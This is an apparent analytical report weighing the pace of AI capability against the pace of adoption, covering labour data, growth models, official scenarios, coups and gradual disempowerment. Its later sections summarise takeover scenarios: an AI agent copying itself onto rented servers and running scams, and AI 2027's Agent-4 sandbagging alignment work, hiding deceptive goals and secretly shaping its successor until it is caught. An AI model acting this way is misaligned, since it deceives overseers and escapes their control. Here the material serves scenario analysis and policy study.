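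Tech Policy Press reports that users said they saved an average of 2.8% of their work hours, and that chatbots created new tasks for 8.4% of workers. In a 37-hour week, that saving is about an hour, which other work can easily absorb and which is unlikely to lead to a raise. The study covers only the first two years of chatbots, so it doesn't measure how today's agents affect jobs.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that labour-force surveys and official records show much smaller effects from AI than experiments and studies of online freelancers do. The review suggests this is probably because organisations take time to reorganise. Experiments also tend to measure one task at a time, and a large gain on a task that takes up a tenth of the week is a small gain overall.

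Americans who used AI every workday earned 40% more per week than non-users of similar age, education and occupation, but this may be because better-paid people adopt new tools first. Workers who used computers in 1984 had a similar pay advantage over non-users, so today's gap is poor evidence that AI raises pay.

The time AI saves may not shorten the working week either. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, describes tech workers who felt far more productive with AI and chose to work longer hours, to the point of burnout. Economic theory allows for either shorter or longer hours, because people who get more done per hour can work less and still produce as much, but they also gain more from each extra hour.

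Large job losses have not appeared, except in a few occupations such as translation and copywriting. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July 2026 that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far (Fortune, 2026). McKinsey found that the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who later reported that it had.

ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that 44% of the organisations using AI in McKinsey's survey are now scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive. But the share who see any effect on operating profit has not grown; it was 39% a year earlier and is now 37%.

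Profit is an imperfect measure of output, though. If every law firm drafts contracts twice as fast, competition may push down fees until clients get most of the benefit. National productivity figures would still capture that gain. A Kansas City Fed analysis cited by Fortune found that productivity had recently picked up, but that a small set of industries accounted for most of the increase.

### Revenue, prices and trust

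By Todd's count in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI developers, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He later put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected it to be $90 billion by the end of that year.

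That is still less than 0.1% of world output. But at the 2025 growth rate it would reach about $2.2 trillion in another two years, or nearly 2%. Todd warns that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which it can do only once. A few heavy spenders can also raise revenue without much change in how most people work.

Prices are also falling. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Lower prices remove one obstacle to adoption, but others remain, such as uncertainty over who is liable for a mistake or who may see a patient's records.

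They also do not make the work good enough to use unchecked. None of the six models in Hong's test for Epoch AI met the standard for employees, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is risky to have them check the results. A person then has to read everything to find the weak part, which uses up some of the time saved.

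Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual work and high standards. But its staff study AI for a living, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the results. Some of the delay in adoption therefore comes from the models' limitations, and better models could remove it. This counts against the strongest version of the diffusion-first view, in which nearly all the important barriers lie outside the AI.

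### What each view predicts

Between spring 2025 and early 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from under two hours to about 12 hours. Over the same period, the share of work hours that AI saved rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. If better models quickly changed ordinary work, that share should have risen much more, even allowing for the heavy users that the survey misses.

| Pattern | Who predicts it | What has happened |
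|---|---|---|
| People start using AI without waiting for their employers | Mainly the pace-first view | Yes. Far more workers than businesses report using it |
| AI developers and programmers use it far more than everyone else | Mainly the pace-first view | Yes. Agents already do much of the coding at AI companies |
| Ordinary use stays shallow and deepens gradually | The diffusion-first view | Yes. Assisted hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in nearly two years |
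| Privacy rules and the cost of mistakes hold back capable AI | The diffusion-first view | Yes, in jobs such as medical secretary |
| Profits and national output respond late | The diffusion-first view | So far. Few companies' profits have changed, and productivity gains are narrow |
| A leap in capability makes whole industries adopt at once | The pace-first view, once AI can do whole jobs | Not yet |

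The first five patterns can all occur together, and none refutes either view. *AI 2027* describes AI transforming research inside one company while most of the economy changes little, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people try new products quickly. The last pattern would better distinguish the two views, and companies' own plans are one way to watch for it.

According to TechInformed, just over 20% of American businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In the Census surveys up to May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months, and by December about a quarter did. Businesses are adopting AI slightly faster than they planned. If capability were removing the barriers to adoption, businesses should start to exceed their plans by a wide margin.

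## Economic growth forecasts under fast capability and slow adoption

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, expects AI to raise productivity by about half a percent in total over ten years. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027 alone under its default settings. Both figures come from standard economic formulas. They differ mainly because Acemoglu starts from the work that companies will find worthwhile to give to AI, while GATE starts from the work that AI could do.

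### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, relies on Hulten's theorem, a rule for turning savings in one part of an economy into a figure for the whole:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose bakeries make up 1% of an economy and a new oven cuts their costs by 20%. The country can bake the same bread with fewer resources, and the savings are worth 0.2% of output. However impressive the oven is, the gain depends only on the bakeries' share of the economy and the size of the cost cut.

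For AI, *AI Economics* (2026) splits the formula into four factors: the share of work AI can do, the part of that work where using it pays, labour's share of costs, and the gain on each task. Acemoglu took his values from earlier studies. AI could help with 19.9% of work, weighted by wages. He assumed it would pay for itself within ten years in 23% of that work, a figure from a study of computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with chatbots in writing and customer service gave an average saving of 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of all costs. The result is

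0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole decade. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, so Acemoglu expects less from harder ones and lowers the estimate to a little over 0.5%.

The 23% is mostly an assumption about adoption, and it strongly affects the forecast. If AI paid for itself in all the work it could help with, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI could also help with half of all work and saved twice as much on each task, the gain would be 14.4%, or about 1.4% a year. That would be a historic boom, but still far below 23%. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable for gains this large.

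Acemoglu based his inputs on the chatbots of 2023, and work has changed since. By mid-2026, American workers' estimates of the time AI saved them implied a potential output gain of about 1.7%, more than twice the gain he expected over a decade. But *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Acemoglu's estimate was still 0.55% in June. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that two months earlier he rejected AI executives' predictions of widespread automation within a few years.

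*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection that updating the inputs would not answer. It argues that Acemoglu sets aside AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although research may be the most important way for AI to raise growth. The essay argues that even a mild change, in which more fields make discoveries with computing-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. Hulten's theorem adds up savings on existing work, so it captures this effect only if someone estimates it separately.

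### What happens when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start from capability. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. In the basic model, companies use machines for a task as soon as it is profitable, without any delay in adoption.

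The outcome then depends mostly on whether the ranking of human tasks by complexity has an upper limit. Without one, some work always remains for people, but if there is a limit because the human brain has finite abilities, machines eventually become able to do every task.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | Growth in output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
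| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | 18% a year, starting sooner | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Depends on investment and later automation | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

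With the paper's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the general level of productivity. The paper starts with Φ at about 61%, 4.6 units of capital and one unit of labour. If capital stays fixed and Φ rises to 82%, output grows by only 31% while wages fall by almost two thirds. After that, further automation adds nothing until the economy builds more machines. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment.

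Once machines can do everything, twice as many machines produce roughly twice as much, so growth doesn't slow as capital accumulates. The long-run growth rate is (*A* − ρ − δ)/η, where *A* is output per unit of capital, ρ is people's impatience to consume, δ is how fast capital wears out, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. The paper's values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18%. If *A* were 0.3, growth would be 8%. Full automation causes the change from ordinary to very fast growth, but the 18% figure depends largely on the value of *A*.

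An extension adds AI that does research. Growth then becomes explosive, and output would in theory become infinite within a finite time, if

Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

where Γ is the share of research tasks machines can do and θ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If ideas get harder to find, with θ at −1, and machines do half of research, growth explodes once they can also do more than 75% of production. But Korinek and Suh make tasks easier to substitute in this extension than in the scenarios above, so a few remaining human tasks hold output back much less.

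A society might choose to keep some jobs human, such as those of judges and priests. In one simulation, a government starts to slow automation in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. Slow diffusion could have the same effect even if no one chose it.

### GATE and the cost of leaving out diffusion

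In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, technology advances at a speed set in advance. In *GATE* (2025), that speed depends on investment, which funds chips and research into better chips and algorithms. Some of the resulting computing power trains AI that can do more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers". Output rises, and part of it is reinvested in computing power.

Two settings matter most for growth. The first is the "FLOP gap", the increase in computing power between the point where AI starts to automate a lot of work and the point where it can do all of it. A small gap makes automation sudden. The second is ρ, which here measures how well tasks substitute for one another (in Korinek and Suh's formula, it measures impatience). The further ρ is below zero, the more the remaining human tasks hold back output.

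Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with ρ at −0.65, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. They then add three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. Even with all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century.

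GATE's developers call its 23% growth figure for 2027 extremely unlikely. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects world growth of 3.4% that year. GATE's investment figures are equally unrealistic. In the model, optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. If a model in which investment drives growth starts with far too much investment, its growth will come too early.

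GATE also omits some things that would raise growth, such as AI's effect on research outside computing. Other omissions make its forecasts too high. Epoch AI notes that GATE's digital workers can replace people at every task without needing robots, and advises against using the results as precise forecasts. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE also leaves out diffusion, which is the most important omission for the diffusion-first view. The model assumes that AI automates every task it can do, so output rises without organizations such as hospitals first having to adopt it.

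Potlogea and Ho warn that people who keep adding bottlenecks to the model may just be forcing it to give the answer they want. That warning is fair for obstacles nobody has measured, but some delays are on record. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. Potlogea and Ho conclude, more convincingly, that the model is a good reason not to rule out explosive growth but doesn't justify confidence that it will happen.

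### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has the best-developed argument for slower growth even when AI is very capable. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He explains this by describing production as a chain of interdependent tasks. For example, the failure of one rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* despite the quality of its other parts.

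Suppose a company has AI design new drugs and people test them. If it completes *x* units of design and *y* units of testing, and the tasks are weak links, its output might be

output = 1 / (½/x + ½/y)

The table compares this with output = √(xy), a formula in which more of one task can make up for a shortage of the other.

| Design (AI) | Testing (people) | Output with weak links | Output with easier substitution |
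|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.99 | 44.7 |

When production has weak links, even infinitely fast design can only double output. Doubling the speed of testing then doubles it again. Jones applies the same reasoning to software, which accounts for about 2% of American output, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

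In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti fit a model like this to American data and find that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same tasks. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk on the paper, about half of past growth came from automation.

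Growth forecasts from weak-link models depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critical essay, cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040, adding less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes the same paper's "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then. In this model, weak links delay fast growth but do not rule it out.

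In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward, because an attacker only has to break one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

Both sides of the debate can use this argument, because a weak link can be a task that AI cannot do or one that the rules do not let it do.

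### Official forecasts and expert surveys

In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth that year and 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* explains that the range depends on how fast AI spreads and how well countries prepare for it. StratNews Global quotes the IMF's condition that the surge in investment must lead to rapid adoption. The range does not include a scenario in which AI can do every job.

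The IMF also estimates that if investors lose confidence in AI, a moderate fall in AI share prices would cut growth by about 0.4 percentage points. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) added that investment could drop even if AI makes companies more productive, because competition might keep profits down. In that case, slow growth for a year or two would be weak evidence about AI's capabilities or how widely people used it.

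The OECD estimated in 2024 that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. It varied its assumptions about adoption and, more modestly, about what AI can do. Acemoglu (2026) cites this range in his slides, *Do we need to redirect AI*. Even the lower end is several times his own estimate of less than 0.07 points a year.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to separating capability from its effects. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that it ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted what would happen to the American economy. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks.

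The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year, only slightly above official forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports forecasts for 2050 under that scenario. The economy would grow 3.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and 55% of adults would be in the labour force, down from about 62%. AI would account for roughly half of that fall, or 10 million jobs. The richest tenth would own 80% of all wealth, the highest share since 1939.

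| Exercise | Result | Does capability vary? | Does adoption vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity up by 0.66% or less in total over ten years | No | No, he fixes the share of work where AI pays |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth of 2% to 18% a year | Yes | Only in the extension with protected jobs |
| GATE | Growth above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks, or 12% at 40% with added obstacles | Yes | No, though obstacles to investment and changing jobs are optional |
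| Jones and Tonetti | From 4% more output by 2040 to 13% annual growth by then | Yes, through the speed of automation | Not separately |
| IMF | 0.1 to 0.8 points more growth a year | No | Yes |
| OECD | 0.25 to 0.6 points more productivity growth a year | Modestly | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% by 2050 after rapid progress | Yes | Each respondent decides |

### How much disagreement remains once capability is fixed

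The survey suggests that most of the disagreement between experts would remain even if they agreed on the pace of AI progress, because it comes mainly from different beliefs about AI's economic effects. When all the experts are asked to assume rapid progress, the growth forecast is 3.5%, still far below 18%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because AI that beats people at "many" tasks still leaves weak links, while Korinek and Suh's 18% requires machines that can do every task. Some disagreement about capability therefore remains. But GATE reaches 20% growth with AI that can do only 30% of tasks, so the tasks AI cannot do don't explain the whole gap.

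The time adoption takes can explain much of the rest. In GATE's formula, if AI does 30% of tasks at no cost and all human workers move to the other 70%, the economy's effective labour rises only about 2.5-fold, even with unlimited digital workers. If investment in buildings and machines keeps up, output rises by about as much.

| Time taken to hand over the 30% | Added growth each year |
|---|---|
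| 5 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 4.6% |
| 40 years | 2.3% |

AI has the same abilities in every row, and the economy ends up the same size. Annual growth would look explosive in the top row but might not look unusual in the bottom one. The same formula gives a total gain of only about 5% if AI takes over 2% of tasks, so GATE is consistent with Jones on software. Their assumptions differ about how much work AI will take on and how soon.

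This also limits the effect that faster AI progress should have on the economists' forecasts. The survey closed before METR's latest figures and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so a 14% probability for the rapid scenario now looks low. But if economists raised it to 50% and still expected growth of 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% otherwise, their average forecast would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. To approach GATE's figures, they would have to change their minds about how quickly companies and governments can adopt such AI.

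## Does pace settle governance, concentration of power and risk?

Even if adoption matters more than pace for economic growth, pace could determine how well governments control AI, who holds power and how dangerous AI becomes. If it does, these three outcomes should be similar in scenarios with the same pace and differ between scenarios with different paces. Published scenario sets allow a rough test. They are weak evidence about the world, because the same authors choose both the pace and the ending, but they show which combinations informed people find plausible.

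### Five scenarios with ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It places them on separate axes for how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the best systems is.

| Scenario | Progress | First ending | Second ending | What separates the endings |
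|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slows as good training data runs out | A Bright Winter: a huge training run disappoints, and people get used to cheap, useful AI | Decentralised Mayhem: the run succeeds, a rival lets anyone download a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards | Whether the training run works |
| Big AI | Steady, with agents that still need supervision | The Agent Economy: agents do 40% of American cognitive work, and profits and unemployment rise | Silicon Blackmail: AI companies threaten to withdraw their services, and governments weaken their rules | How the companies use their leverage |
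| Diplomacy | Fast, with some restrictions after an incident | Licensed Utopia: researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and a treaty licenses a few companies | Unstable Pause: AI reasoning becomes unreadable, and the United States and China start to loosen their limits | Progress in safety research |
| Arms Race | Fast, in secret state projects | Hot War: China invades Taiwan, and automated forces escalate the fighting | Multipolar World: China blockades Taiwan, and both powers pause some military AI | Leaders' choices in a crisis |
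| Take-off | Very fast, as AI automates AI research | The Cognitive Revolution: AI brings abundance and mostly serves human welfare | Loss of Control: AIs with other goals take over and confine people to part of the Earth | What the AIs want |

In four of the five scenarios, progress is about equally fast until the endings diverge, and something other than pace separates them. The exception is Plateau, whose worse ending begins with a jump in capability. This gives some support to the view that pace matters most, although the damage also depends on a company's decision to release its model.

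Whole scenarios with a similar pace can end differently too. AI speeds up its own development in Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, yet Diplomacy can end in a treaty and Arms Race in a war. Pace can also change without changing the outcome. A few companies hold enormous power in both Big AI, where progress is steady, and Licensed Utopia, where it is fast.

The way the think tank built the set limits this test. According to the Centre for Future Generations, its researchers began with 25 factors, kept nine, and allowed each a yes or no answer, giving 512 combinations. They then discarded those they found implausible or irrelevant. They left out rapid uptake of AI because they thought it depended mostly on other factors, such as capability and competition. They also ruled out combinations with an arms race but no automated AI research. Both choices build part of the pace-first view into the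 set, so it cannot show whether adoption changes outcomes independently or whether an arms race needs fast progress.

The second choice is open to doubt. The Centre for Future Generations itself notes that American controls on chip exports have already intensified competition with China. But it reserves the term "arms race" for a contest in which each government launches a project worth over $10 billion, or an equivalent effort, to gain a decisive advantage.

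### What official scenarios add

Governments and international bodies give pace very different roles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts its scenarios by pace alone. Its paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores each future on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and assigns no probabilities. The paper covers what AI can do and largely leaves out the consequences, so it can't be used to test whether pace decides them.

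Its range of scenarios has also become outdated quickly. In the first, AI stays at roughly its late-2025 level, which it has already far surpassed. In the third, "Progress Continues", AI can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer by 2030. At its current rate of growth, METR's time horizon would pass a working month within ten months, more than two years ahead of that scenario, at least for well-specified software work.

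The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) makes pace one of two axes, crossing AI progress with how well prepared workers are. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats capability as one of six uncertain factors, but also uses it to sort its five scenarios into three groups. Two of the groups contain a pair of scenarios with the same capability score, which is the closest any of these sets comes to a controlled comparison. The same office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), written in 2023, has another such pair. The table gives all five newer scenarios and three of the five older ones. Higher scores mean more capable AI, wider access to it, better safety, more use and more international cooperation.

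| Set and scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026: Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026: Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2026: Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2026: Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023: Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023: Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
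| 2023: AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but are at opposite ends of the scale for cooperation. In the older set, AI Disappoints and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge are at opposite ends for capability but have the same scores for access and safety. Despite the equal safety scores, a failure could do far more damage in Knife's Edge, where one system may be so capable that nobody can evaluate it fully.

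The selection process for the 2023 set probably exaggerates how much outcomes vary at a given level of capability. Officials cut 32 combinations to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. In the newer set, only one scenario has very high capability. It combines an arms race, AI with hidden goals and an American partnership with "extreme power", so readers cannot tell how much of the harm comes from fast progress. The 2023 set has two scenarios at that level, and one of them is fairly safe.

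### When governments run out of time

A government's response comes too late if it takes longer than the time between a clear warning and irreversible harm. Suppose that gap is 18 months. A law that takes three years would come too late, but an emergency order that takes one month would not. If events move three times as fast, the gap shrinks to six months. That changes the outcome only for responses that take between six and 18 months, so the law is still too late and the order still works.

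The Centre for Future Generations finds that rule-making is too slow for the technology across its scenarios, "regardless of specific AI capabilities assumed". Its example is the EU's AI Act, which took over three years to pass. If governments are too slow at every pace of AI progress in the scenarios, pace does not explain why they fail to keep up.

Some governments in these stories have time to act but still fail. In Decentralised Mayhem, campaigners call for regulation before the attacks begin, but governments leave downloadable models unregulated because public services find them useful. In Silicon Blackmail, the EU has new data-protection rules ready but waters them down because European businesses cannot do without American AI.

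In Diplomacy, by contrast, governments act while AI is improving fast. An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and cryptocurrency theft. The harm is small and easy to understand, and the American president soon asks companies to pause new releases. Researchers had warned of similar behaviour earlier, but their papers were too technical to persuade politicians to act.

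That account is optimistic, because the first serious incident may not be both public and small. In *AI 2027*, the warning signs stay inside one company for months, so officials have little time to act once they find out. Officials could gain some time by preparing emergency powers in advance and requiring companies to report what their internal models can do.

Neither set of British scenarios can settle how much time governments need, because both deliberately leave out any response by the British government. Officials want to use the scenarios to test possible responses.

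Pace, then, is one of several influences on governance. It becomes decisive if progress is hidden from governments and the harm becomes irreversible within months. If warnings are public and officials already have the powers they need, political will and leverage over companies probably matter more than pace.

### Who ends up with power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

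They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI that many institutions later use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

Pace matters most for exclusive access, because automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability. The routes that rely on loyalty depend more on diffusion, since an army must use AI widely before that AI can help overthrow the government. A state that automated its army over 20 years would run the same risk as one that did it in two, unless it used the extra time to add safeguards. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards such as military AI that refuses illegal orders, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared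 access to the most dangerous capabilities.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, by contrast, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power relative to others by spreading a general-purpose technology across their whole economy, even if another country leads the most glamorous industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power because machine tools and new manufacturing methods spread through so many of its industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States made wider use of computers and kept its lead. Ding attributes much of the difference to education that produced large numbers of competent engineers, not just a few brilliant ones.

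Slow Burn follows a similar logic. The United States keeps a narrow lead in the best models, but China grows more competitive because it is good at large-scale deployment and manufacturing.

Davidson and colleagues ask whether a few people could take over a state, perhaps within months, while Ding asks which states come out ahead over decades. Their arguments conflict only if a lead in AI brings a decisive military advantage before other countries have time to adopt the technology. Ding's historical cases cannot rule that out, because no machine tool or computer of the time could improve its own design.

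Transformation Economy raises another problem for Ding, because in it Britain adopts AI about as widely as it can yet grows weaker. Two American companies supply most of the AI, profits flow abroad, and only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. The Government Office for Science also warns that access to the best systems may depend on a country's alliances. A company that rents AI over the internet can lose it overnight, unlike a nineteenth-century factory that owned its machine tools. In Silicon Blackmail, three companies even gain power over governments because everyone uses their products. Widespread use therefore strengthens a country only if it can supply its own AI or switch to another provider.

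The pace of capability progress contributes to the risk of a coup. It would be decisive if a group had a large, secret lead and AI that could replace the people who might resist. Over decades, pace matters less to national power than diffusion and control of supply, unless a lead in capability quickly becomes a military lead.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

Pace looks most dangerous in scenarios where an AI suddenly outsmarts everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that requires neither such a moment nor an AI that plots against people.

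The argument starts with why institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can punish leaders who ignore them by voting, striking or refusing to fight. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in each role, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Competition forces even managers who dislike the trend to follow it.

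The effects also reinforce one another. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, for example, a government has more reason to please them than to please its unemployed citizens, and it may pass laws that speed up automation. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent because rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could eventually become permanent.

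In the Transformation Economy scenario, people begin to lose influence even though AI is mostly safe and only about as capable as an average person. They still approve the important decisions, but they overrule AI less and less often. Income tax receipts fall along with wages. The Government Office for Science expects people to lose more influence as they delegate decisions, "even if systems remain secure".

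In The Cognitive Revolution, the happier ending of Take-off, people are healthy and rich, but many withdraw from politics and feel that they are no longer in control. The AIs' goals determine whether people live well or badly in Take-off, but people have given up most of their power before either ending begins.

One objection is that people could use AI to defend their interests. If every citizen had a trustworthy AI adviser, voters might understand policy better than they do now. People could also keep their incomes by owning shares in AI companies. But an adviser only helps if someone has to listen to the person it advises, and property rights only last if the state keeps enforcing them. The argument is weakest on timing, because democracies have many years to notice the problem and change course. It is hard to predict whether they would, since each step would probably look reasonable and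 bring real benefits.

This danger depends more on how capable AI eventually becomes and how much people hand over to it than on how fast it gets there. The British scores make capability and speed easy to confuse, because they measure the level AI reaches by 2030, and only fast progress can reach a high level by then. A world that reached the same level in 2050 could lose just as much. Slow adoption would protect people more than slow research would, but only while institutions resisted the pressure to automate.

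Misuse is different because, at a given level of capability, the risk depends mostly on access and defences. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but Open Frontier is much less safe because anyone can download models nearly as good as the best and attackers generally outpace defenders. Faster progress still adds to the danger by giving defenders less time to prepare for each new ability.

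Pace is a secondary factor in gradual disempowerment and a contributing factor in misuse. It comes closest to deciding whether a sudden AI takeover happens, if safety research needs more years than a race allows. Even then, the outcome depends on whether the AIs have harmful goals, which pace alone does not determine.

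## Decisions to race, slow down or pause

Decisions by developers and governments partly determine how much time safety researchers get. In *AI 2027*, a committee decides in a single vote. *AI 2040*, the same group's next scenario, describes an agreement between the United States and China that gives researchers ten more years.

### One vote, two endings

The Oversight Committee that votes in October 2027 includes OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. Safety researchers show the committee two findings about Agent-4. Adding random noise to copies of the model makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But these tools often raise false alarms, and nobody has caught Agent-4 doing anything openly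 hostile. Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would give up America's two-month lead unless the government attacked Chinese data centres or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

The AI Futures Project wrote one ending in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and another in which it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and the President sides with them.

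In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside experts and cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. The copies contradict one another when questioned separately, which exposes the deception. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
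|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Who controls the best AI | Officially OpenBrain and the government, but in practice the AI itself | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials |
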